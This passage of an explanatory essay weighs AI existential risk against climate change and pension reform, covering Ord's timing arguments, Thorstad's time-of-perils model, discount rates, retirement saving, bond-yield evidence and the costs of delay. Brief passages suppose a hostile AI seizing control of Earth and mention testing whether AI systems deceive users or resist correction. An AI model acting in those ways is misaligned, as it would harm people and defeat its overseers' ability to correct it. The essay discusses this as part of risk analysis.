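- Training and better organisation pay off for longer.
- Recruiting people and raising money can lead to further growth. Ord thought an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, and adding more people at the end cannot replace the missing years.

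Ord guessed that direct research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. Experts surveyed at the time gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, which left decades to recruit people first. Cotton-Barratt accepted most of this but added that if AI might arrive early, some direct research has to start early too. A reader had made a similar point in reply to Ord's essay the day after it appeared.

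In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI, but he thinks specialists in AI risk may have gone too far in that direction. When a specialist's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that about half the time it is still the best after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. His example is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He co-founded it in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, which few one-year projects could match.

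### Soon, sudden and sharp

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a simpler test, which gives priority to existential risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. A risk is soon if it may strike before others have a chance to deal with it, sudden if it does its damage too quickly for people to respond, and sharp if smaller disasters are unlikely to come first and serve as warnings. The table applies this test to the three cases.

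| | Soon? | Sudden? | Sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Possibly within a few years, possibly not for decades | Yes if AI rapidly improves itself, less so if it meets bottlenecks | Possibly, since the time between a first serious accident and an irreversible one could be short |
| Climate change | Harm has begun, but the worst would come later | Mostly gradual, with some chance of abrupt changes | No, heatwaves and floods already give warning |
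| Pensions | The main US funds may run out in the early 2030s | No, the gap builds up over decades | No, actuaries report on it every year |

AI ranks first on this test, though its scores for suddenness and sharpness depend on disputed forecasts. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that institutions control the pace of change, AI looks more like climate change and pensions.

Warnings also help only if people act on them. Ord reports that many people in biosecurity expected Covid-19 to frighten governments into preparing for worse pandemics, at least for a while. Instead, the United States and Britain spent disappointingly little on preparation, and public responses soon split along political lines. A government can therefore still be unprepared for a risk that is not sharp.

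The size of the existential risk matters too. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. He now thinks the climate figure should be lower. The world is no longer on the highest emissions path used in climate projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range means that extreme warming is less likely, but so is mild warming.

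Climate change also has early and late scenarios. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that if climate change causes very large damage within a decade, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback, not the steady build-up of industrial emissions. Preparing for that would mean monitoring ice sheets and planning emergency responses, while preparing for the late scenario would mainly mean cutting emissions.

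Ord's test has two limits when a government uses it to compare all three problems. It was meant for existential risks, so pensions would fail it however urgent reform became. It also doesn't measure what people lose by waiting, which can be a lot for climate change even though little of it happens suddenly. Cotton-Barratt's model fits pensions badly as well. Actuaries know roughly how much money would close a pension shortfall, so success doesn't rise with the logarithm of effort, and Cotton-Barratt advises modelling such problems directly.

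### Thorstad's challenge

Cotton-Barratt's ratio compares one existential risk with another, so it cannot show that either deserves priority over poverty, pensions or climate adaptation. Many philosophers argue for that priority by appealing to the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. They often add that existential risk this century is very high, which seems to strengthen the argument.

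The philosopher David Thorstad argues that it does the reverse. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, and in every century humanity has the same chance *r* of going extinct. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

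With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth this century plus everything expected after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The value of the project is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

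The level of risk cancels out, so removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century however high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and the future it saves is worth five centuries. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point, but the future it saves is worth fifty centuries, so both reductions are worth half a century.

Thorstad's later version, *High risk, low reward*, relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century when the risk is 20%, and 50 times as much when it is 0.2%. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as the present century when the risk is 20%. Both reductions are worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to benefit.

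A tenth of a century's value is still a great deal. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction by two percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that prevents 160 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. Thorstad accepts that benefits like this may make some projects worth funding, but disputes the claim that preventing extinction is so valuable that it outweighs nearly everything else.

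### Why extreme priority needs a short dangerous period

That claim can survive if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they gain the power to destroy themselves and before they learn to control it. Suppose risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then falls to a much lower level, *r*ₗ. The value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk becomes

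f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_safe

where V_safe = v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part can never exceed one century. The second can be enormous, but only if people are likely to get through the rest of the dangerous period and the risk afterwards is very low. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

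| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*High risk, low reward* compares this to a person with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should do almost anything to survive. If it lasts a year, survival is very unlikely whatever the person does, so money is better spent on making the remaining days pleasant.

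One of several arguments that the dangerous period will be short is that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller, as the argument requires. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would take twenty times as many people into account as it does now, but even that increase would be too small.

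Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but doubts that it applies. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk comes from consumption, as it does with carbon emissions, whereas AI and engineered diseases become more dangerous as technology advances. Safety research can also create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. Finally, the result depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, but each country gains by leaving others to pay.

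Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. A Mars colony would offer little protection against a hostile AI that had already taken control of Earth.

Humanity would be unlikely to survive many centuries at such a high level of risk. At 1 in 6 per century, the chance of lasting ten centuries is about 16%. The dangerous period will therefore probably end fairly soon, either because the risk falls or because humanity goes extinct.

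Thorstad leaves aside the argument that matters most for AI, which is that safe and very capable AI could itself end the danger. This argument has some merit because the risk from developing advanced AI may be concentrated in one dangerous period, whereas the risk from asteroids is roughly constant from century to century. If people get through that period with AI they can trust, that AI might prevent pandemics and wars and stop anyone from building a hostile rival.

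Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, lists 18 premises that this argument may need. For example, the AI has to be powerful enough to deal with the other risks, it has to remain safe indefinitely, and malicious groups have to be unable to gain control of it. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that they were all true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.0004%.

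Rethink Priorities says these figures are only illustrations. The premises are related, since an AI that could prevent pandemics could probably also stop a hostile rival. Some premises may not be needed. If each had a 95% chance of being true, the combined chance would be 40%. A short dangerous period followed by lasting safety seems possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

### Tiny and invented probabilities

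A low probability does not defeat the argument for extreme priority if the stakes are large enough. Take someone who gives the bottom-left case in the last table, worth 160 centuries, a 0.56% chance of being right, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century. For this person, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about one century:

0.56% × 160 + 99.44% × 0.1 ≈ 1.0

About nine-tenths of that value comes from a possibility that the person thinks is almost certainly false. The share would be even larger if the risk in the safe period were lower. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of an enormous benefit overrides everything else. Anyone could exploit this reasoning by telling a story about a disaster with large enough stakes.

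Another objection is that the probabilities are unreliable even when they aren't tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that giving a number to speculation makes it look like evidence. Governments have to choose between risks, and they spend little on preventing alien invasions. The record of AI forecasts supports part of this objection, since nobody can check predictions of human extinction against results.

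Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events are still useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so this is partly a defence of the company's product. Stating a probability lets others check over time who forecasts AI progress well, and Hickman recommends using such forecasts alongside scenario planning. The argument is convincing for near-term questions about AI. It does less to justify a probability of extinction, because someone who forecasts near-term AI progress well may not forecast extinction well.

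A better reply is that a government can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number. If it spends nothing on AI safeguards, it acts as though their expected benefit is smaller than their cost. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't entitle the mayor to assume it won't.

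The charge of fanaticism also fails against anyone who thinks the danger is substantial. Ord's estimate of 10% for AI may be wrong, but it is not tiny, and people buy insurance against much smaller risks. The charge is more serious for individual projects. Even if the total risk is 10%, one research grant might lower it by only a billionth or accidentally increase it. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many future lives are at stake.

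Some decision theories avoid fanaticism by giving very small probabilities less weight or ignoring them. Rethink Priorities notes that these theories would depend much less on the time-of-perils argument. Their weakness is that any cut-off is arbitrary. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore a thousand such risks, even though the chance of at least one occurring would be about one in a thousand.

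Governments can avoid much of the problem by counting only their own living citizens and working out how effective a programme would have to be. The formula is

required reduction in risk = cost / (population × value of preventing one death)

Suppose a country of 50 million people values preventing a death at $5 million and is considering a $1 billion programme of AI safeguards. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by at least 1 in 250,000. Officials can discuss whether it could achieve that without knowing whether the total risk is 1% or 20%.

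The threshold is low enough that supporters of a defence against aliens might also claim to meet it. So the government should ask for evidence of how the danger would arise and how the programme would reduce it. Researchers can test whether existing AI systems deceive their users or resist correction, and whether a safeguard stops them. These tests can't prove that the safeguard will work on a much more capable system, but nobody can test a defence against aliens at all.

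## Discount rates, the chance of catastrophe and saving for old age

A government that values a safeguard by the deaths it prevents also has to decide how much a death prevented in fifty years counts today. Climate policy and pension contributions raise the same question, because people pay for them decades before most of the benefits arrive. Economists answer it with a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts the later it arrives. Part of that rate can reflect the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit, so a person's beliefs about AI affect how much climate policy or a pension is worth to them now.

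### The Ramsey rule

Economists often calculate the discount rate, *r*, with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

*g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. δ is the rate at which wellbeing itself counts for less because it comes later. A benefit *t* years away has a weight of e^(−rt).

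The best-known dispute about these values is between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern led a review of climate change for the British government in 2006, and Nordhaus, of Yale, criticised the review's discount rate.

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Weight of a harm 50 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 6% |

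To prevent $1 billion of damage in 50 years, Stern would therefore spend up to about $500 million today and Nordhaus about $64 million. Stern argued on ethical grounds that people's wellbeing matters equally whenever they are born. Nordhaus set his discount rate to match the returns people actually earn on investments. If those returns are 5.5%, he reasoned, a government that accepts a 1.4% return from climate policy could leave its descendants better off by investing the money elsewhere. That is true only if the government invests the money and passes on the proceeds.

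The growth term accounts for 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although people often describe this as a dispute about δ. The distinction matters because the case against discounting is strongest for lives. In the Giblin lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister pointed out that a 5% rate applied to lives would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. This is a good argument for a low δ, but not against the growth term, which is included because a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

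### Extinction as a discount rate

Stern's 0.1% represents the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from any cause, not impatience, and adds up to about 9.5% over a century. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk per century works out at 0.18% a year, which would lower the weight on a benefit 50 years away only from 0.50 to 0.48. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone soon would have to use a much larger number, which would make every distant benefit worth less, whether it is a flood avoided in 2076 or a pension paid that year.

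How much less depends on whether the danger lasts. The table adds two kinds of AI risk to Stern's discount rate: a hazard rate of 1% a year that never ends, and a 20% chance of catastrophe during a single dangerous period that is over within ten years.

| Added risk | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1% a year, lasting | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
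| One 20% chance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The one-time danger multiplies every later weight by 0.8 and then has no further effect, while the lasting one keeps compounding. The two are easy to confuse. A 20% chance over ten years is equivalent to about 2.2% a year, and an analyst who kept applying that rate for the full 50 years would get a weight of 0.16 instead of 0.40.

Many people who worry about AI expect a dangerous period that ends either in catastrophe or in AI they can trust. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, they should value long-term climate policy about a fifth less, which is much too small a reduction to justify dropping it.

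Adding an AI hazard to Nordhaus's rate is harder to justify, because market returns may already reflect investors' fears of extinction. A hazard also justifies a higher discount rate only if it would leave nobody to benefit. If a disaster left survivors poor, savings and a stable climate would be worth more to them than to people today, so the chance of such a disaster is a reason to discount less.

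### Much faster growth

AI could also change the growth term. If consumption grew by 10% a year instead of 1.3%, Stern's discount rate would rise to 10.1%, and the weight on effects 50 years away would fall from 50% to 0.6%. People in 50 years would be about 150 times as rich as today and could easily repair storm damage. Growth this fast would reduce the weight far more than a 20% chance of extinction would.

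Such growth is uncertain, though. If the two growth rates are equally likely, the correct method is to average the two weights, which gives 25%. Averaging the growth rates first would give less than 6%. A boom with a 50% chance can therefore at most halve the weight of a distant harm.

Growth also matters less if the harm grows with the economy. Suppose climate change destroys 2% of income, however large income is. When people are 150 times as rich, they lose 150 times as many dollars, but with an η of 1 each dollar matters 150 times less. The two effects cancel, so only δ discounts the harm. Growth also only helps people who share in it. If a farmer's income stays the same while the owners of AI companies get rich, a drought hurts the farmer as much as it would have without AI.

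### Should people still save for retirement?

Some people see little reason to save for retirement because of what they expect from AI. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he does not pay into his 401(k), an American retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Elon Musk told listeners of Peter Diamandis's podcast in January 2026 not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI would create so much abundance that savings wouldn't matter.

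The table compares someone who keeps saving with someone who stops.

| What happens before retirement | Result for someone who saved | Result for someone who stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Gave up some spending | Lost nothing |
| AI makes everyone rich | Gave up some spending | Lost nothing |
| AI takes the person's job, and the gains go mostly to owners | Has money to live on and perhaps a share of the gains | Depends on the state or on family |
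| Life continues much as now | Has a pension | Has too little, with few years to catch up |

Soares is thinking of catastrophe and Musk of abundance that everyone shares. If either is right, a saver has only missed some earlier spending. Someone who stops saving loses much more if both are wrong. The worker in the first section had to start saving 6,000 a year at 37 to have 300,000 at 65. If that worker waits ten years to see whether AI makes saving pointless, and it doesn't, saving the same amount each year will produce only 154,000. Reaching 300,000 would then take 11,700 a year.

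In economists' standard model of saving, if savings will be useful only with probability *q*, the best plan multiplies the ratio of retirement spending to current spending by q^(1/η), where η measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, a 20% chance of shared abundance and a 60% chance that savings will be needed. With a *q* of 60% and an η of 2, the factor is 0.77, so this person should plan for retirement spending about 23% lower, relative to current spending, than they otherwise would. Even with a *q* of 10%, the factor is 0.32, so they should still save something unless other income would cover their retirement spending.

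Stopping altogether therefore makes sense only for people who are nearly certain they won't need the money. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, may be that certain. If so, his decision fits his beliefs, but it is a poor guide for anyone less sure.

Musk's advice also assumes that people without savings will receive a share of the abundance. Governments might arrange this, but none has promised to. If people's shares instead depend on what they own when AI takes over most work, expecting abundance is a reason to save more.

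Savers' choice of assets could matter as well. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models AI that automates most human labour. In the model, economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the return on safe assets falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%. A saver who held only safe bonds would miss most of the boom. This is one model, and shares would probably fall sharply if AI disappointed investors.

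The prospect of losing a job also affects where to keep savings. Many pension schemes don't allow withdrawals before a fixed age, so someone who fears losing work in the 2030s may want to keep more of their savings in an ordinary account.

### What interest rates imply about AI

A saver who lends to a government earns the real interest rate, the return after inflation. If most investors shared Soares's or Musk's expectations, they would want to spend now, and governments would have to offer much higher rates to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to test what investors believe. In the Ramsey rule, the risk of extinction should raise real rates through δ, and expected explosive growth should raise them through *g*. Share prices are harder to interpret because growth may raise them while the risk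 of extinction lowers them.

Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues proposed the test. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from the end of March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. His scenario is growth of about 30% a year, which would imply a real rate of around 30% if η were 1. He thinks the test can rule out confidence in that scenario but could hardly detect growth of 5%.

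The test also has trouble detecting moderate probabilities. Suppose investors see a chance *p* that, within ten years, an extreme outcome will make money worthless to them, because they are either dead or have everything they want. To compensate them, the yearly yield on a bond lasting *T* years has to rise by −ln(1 − p)/T.

| Chance of an extreme outcome within ten years | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
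|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That yield would be very hard to reconcile with a widely held belief in a 50% chance but easy to reconcile with a belief in a 10% chance, especially on the 30-year bond, where the effect of a 10% chance is smaller than many ordinary movements in interest rates.

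Markets could also be wrong. An investor who bets on extinction cannot collect afterwards, so the bet pays off only if other investors come to expect extinction too while there is still time to spend the money. People who expect transformative AI soon therefore have less reason to trade on that belief, which makes market prices a less reliable guide to the chance of catastrophe than to, say, inflation.

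Increased borrowing can also explain the recent rise in yields, so the rise does not show that investors now expect transformative AI soon. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade as AI companies and governments sold more bonds. Fortune (2026) put sales of highly rated US corporate bonds at about $1.7 trillion by the end of July, 27% ahead of the previous year's pace. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argued there that these sales had raised the government's borrowing costs by drawing money away from government bonds.

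Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argues that government deficits, rather than AI borrowing, are keeping long-term yields up. In early November, AI investments fell sharply on fears of tighter regulation of data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen if AI borrowing had been keeping them up. One week is a short test, particularly if investors expected companies to go ahead with the borrowing they had already planned.

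### Why yields fall when new models come out

Looking only at the days around AI news avoids some of these problems. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major model releases. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and a July 2026 update extended this to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

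Bond yields fell around the AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth or a higher risk of extinction. (MIT Sloan's summary says that bond *prices* fell, but a lower yield means a higher price.) The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

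Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the pattern by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For the 17 "faster" releases, the figure was 0.7%. The result for all releases was not statistically significant over a window twice as long. Dropping any single release made little difference, which matters because two models came out days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023.

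In the simplest interpretation, the fall in yields after the average release means either that expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because, with an η of 2, a change in growth affects yields twice as much as an equal change in δ. Over 30 releases, the total would be a fall of about 1.5 points in expected yearly growth or 2.9 points in the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress did either, and Andrews and Farboodi themselves look for other explanations.

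The pattern may not hold for all AI models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added models whose weights anyone can download, covering 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by about the same amount around open ones and barely changed overall. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Investors may have reacted differently to similar technology because they expect open models to spread the gains more widely, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

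If the fall is real, it is still compatible with faster growth. In Maresca's model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer, so they save more even though the economy as a whole grows faster. In the economist Ricardo Caballero's more optimistic version, wealthy owners save much of their gains, which pushes interest rates down.

Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt and could lower yields by 0.7 points (1.01 points elsewhere in the article). Andrews and Farboodi's data give this explanation little support. If US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against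 a US default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no clear pattern. Corporate bond yields also fell.

Nobody has yet established which explanation is right, so a fall in yields after a release should not count as evidence for long timelines. The level of interest rates is more informative, but only about whether investors are confident that an extreme outcome is near.

### Counting only people alive today

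The choice of discount rate can decide whether a policy with benefits fifty years away is worthwhile. It matters much less for preventing a catastrophe that could happen within a decade, since even at a rate of 7% a benefit ten years away keeps about half its value. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use that rate to argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if it gives no weight to future generations.

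They start from Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

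Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade and assume that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

- A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
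- Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The package passes even with these cautious values. But the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. If the true figure were below about 0.08 points, the benefits to living Americans would not cover the full $400 billion.

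The result is also less relevant to AI than it seems, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. If the shorter timelines are right, spreading the risk evenly over a century may understate the danger from AI in the next decade.

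They prefer this method partly because voters could accept it. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and it would soon lose office.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies a similar method to AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000.

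The main version of Jones's model has a single 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. In 10 million simulations with other values, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

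The 15.8% is inconsistent with Jones's own assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million a life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return about 40 cents. The cause appears to be mismatched units. The model values a life in years of income but measures spending against ten years' income, which makes life ten times too valuable relative to spending.

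With matching units, a 1% risk would justify no spending in the main version. Jones's published results would apply to risks ten times as large, so a 5% risk would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year and a 10% risk 15.8%. Many AI researchers give estimates in that range, and the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Jones's minimum of 1% of GDP can be checked without the model. Over ten years it would cost $8,500 per person, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Jones's assumptions imply a reduction of only about 0.03 points. But they also imply that the first few billion dollars are hardly more effective per dollar than the next few hundred billion, which seems unlikely for a problem on which governments have spent so little.

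Lashkari raises further objections in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Covid killed identifiable people and the costs of fighting it were clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody knows exactly what the spending would achieve. Surveys of AI researchers may exaggerate the risk. Extinction may also be worse than the sum of individual deaths, and a value of life based on small personal risks would miss this. Some people dislike unknown odds so much that they plan for the worst plausible case, which would justify spending more.

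Lashkari also questions whether safety spending can be separated from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build AI. If a safeguard delays a useful medicine by a year, that delay is a drawback of the safeguard, even though no government's budget includes it.

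## What a delay costs in each case

Calculations like Jones's test whether a policy is worth its cost. A government that accepts a policy can still put it off, so it also needs to know what people would lose by waiting ten years to start work on each risk. Delaying pension reform would mostly cost money and change who pays. Delaying work on climate change would add a fraction of a degree of warming, and delaying work on AI would raise the chance of being unprepared for it.

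### Pensions

US Social Security has one reserve fund for retirement and another for disability. According to the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, the two together can pay full benefits until 2034. After that, the system can pay only what it collects, which would cover about 83% of benefits. The retirement fund alone runs out in late 2032, when its income would cover 78% of its benefits.

The table shows three ways to keep Social Security solvent for 75 years. The first two rows come from the Congressional Research Service. The third comes from *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits.

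| Change needed | If Congress acts in 2026 | If it waits until 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payroll tax, now 12.4% | by 4.25 points | by 4.90 points |
| Or cut everyone's benefits | by 25.2% | by 28.5% |
| Or cut only new pensioners' benefits | by 30% | not enough, even if they get nothing |

Waiting eight years makes the required tax increase about 15% larger, mostly because there is less time to collect the money. A tax that starts in 2034 has 67 years to raise it instead of 75, which alone makes the increase about 12% larger. To that extent, waiting moves the cost from today's workers and pensioners to later ones rather than making the country poorer.

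A change in the forecast can matter more than a year's delay. The shortfall grew by 0.60 points this year, but moving the 75-year period forward by a year would have added only 0.07 points on its own.

Delay is hardest on people close to retirement. By 2034, cutting only new pensioners' benefits could no longer close the gap, because most of the benefits would be going to people who had already retired. A 22% cut to an expected pension of $24,000 a year would remove $5,280 a year. Replacing that for 20 years would take savings of about $72,000 at retirement, if they earn 4% a year after inflation. Someone with 30 years' notice could save that much by putting aside $1,280 a year, but someone with five years' notice would need to put aside $13,250 a year. Someone aged 75 can usually only spend less.

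Waiting also leaves fewer options. The committee says that taxing all earnings, instead of only the first $184,500, would once have restored solvency but would now close about half the gap.

A full ten-year delay would last beyond 2034. If the required tax rise kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 5.1 points by the end of 2036. By then, pensioners would also have had about two years of reduced payments, or four if Congress didn't let the retirement fund draw on the disability fund.

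Canada acted sooner. In the mid-1990s its chief actuary warned that the Canada Pension Plan's reserve would run out by 2015 and that contributions would have to exceed 14% of covered earnings by 2030. In 1997 the federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from about 6% to 9.9% by 2003 and to invest the extra money. Canadian workers started paying more much earlier, but they avoided a sudden cut in benefits.

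### Climate change

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that people will emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year, a little more than in 2025. Emissions from fossil fuels will probably fall by 0.4%, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. However, Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) says peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia will more than offset this fall, bringing the total to a record high.

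The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. For 1.5°C it is 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate.

Scientists can calculate such a budget because warming rises almost in proportion to total emissions. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions add up, oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each tonne, which roughly makes up for this. If emissions stopped, the oceans would continue to remove carbon dioxide, which has a cooling effect, but they would also take up less heat from the air. These effects roughly cancel as well, so the temperature would stay about the same for centuries instead of falling back. The central estimate is

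extra warming = 0.45°C × emissions in billions of tonnes / 1,000

Ten more years of emissions at the present rate would add 433 billion tonnes, causing about 0.2°C of warming. This agrees with an estimate by the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, quoted in PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says*, that every five years of delay adds at least a tenth of a degree to peak warming.

Delay also leaves less time to cut emissions. If they fall in a straight line from *E* tonnes a year to zero over *T* years, the total is *E* × *T* / 2, so a budget *B* allows

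T = 2B / E

The next table applies this to three warming limits. The budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C are the figures in CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) minus this year's emissions.

| Warming limit | Budget left at the end of 2026 (billion tonnes) | Time to reach zero if cuts start now | Time to reach zero if cuts start ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 7 years | none, the budget is overspent by about 280 |
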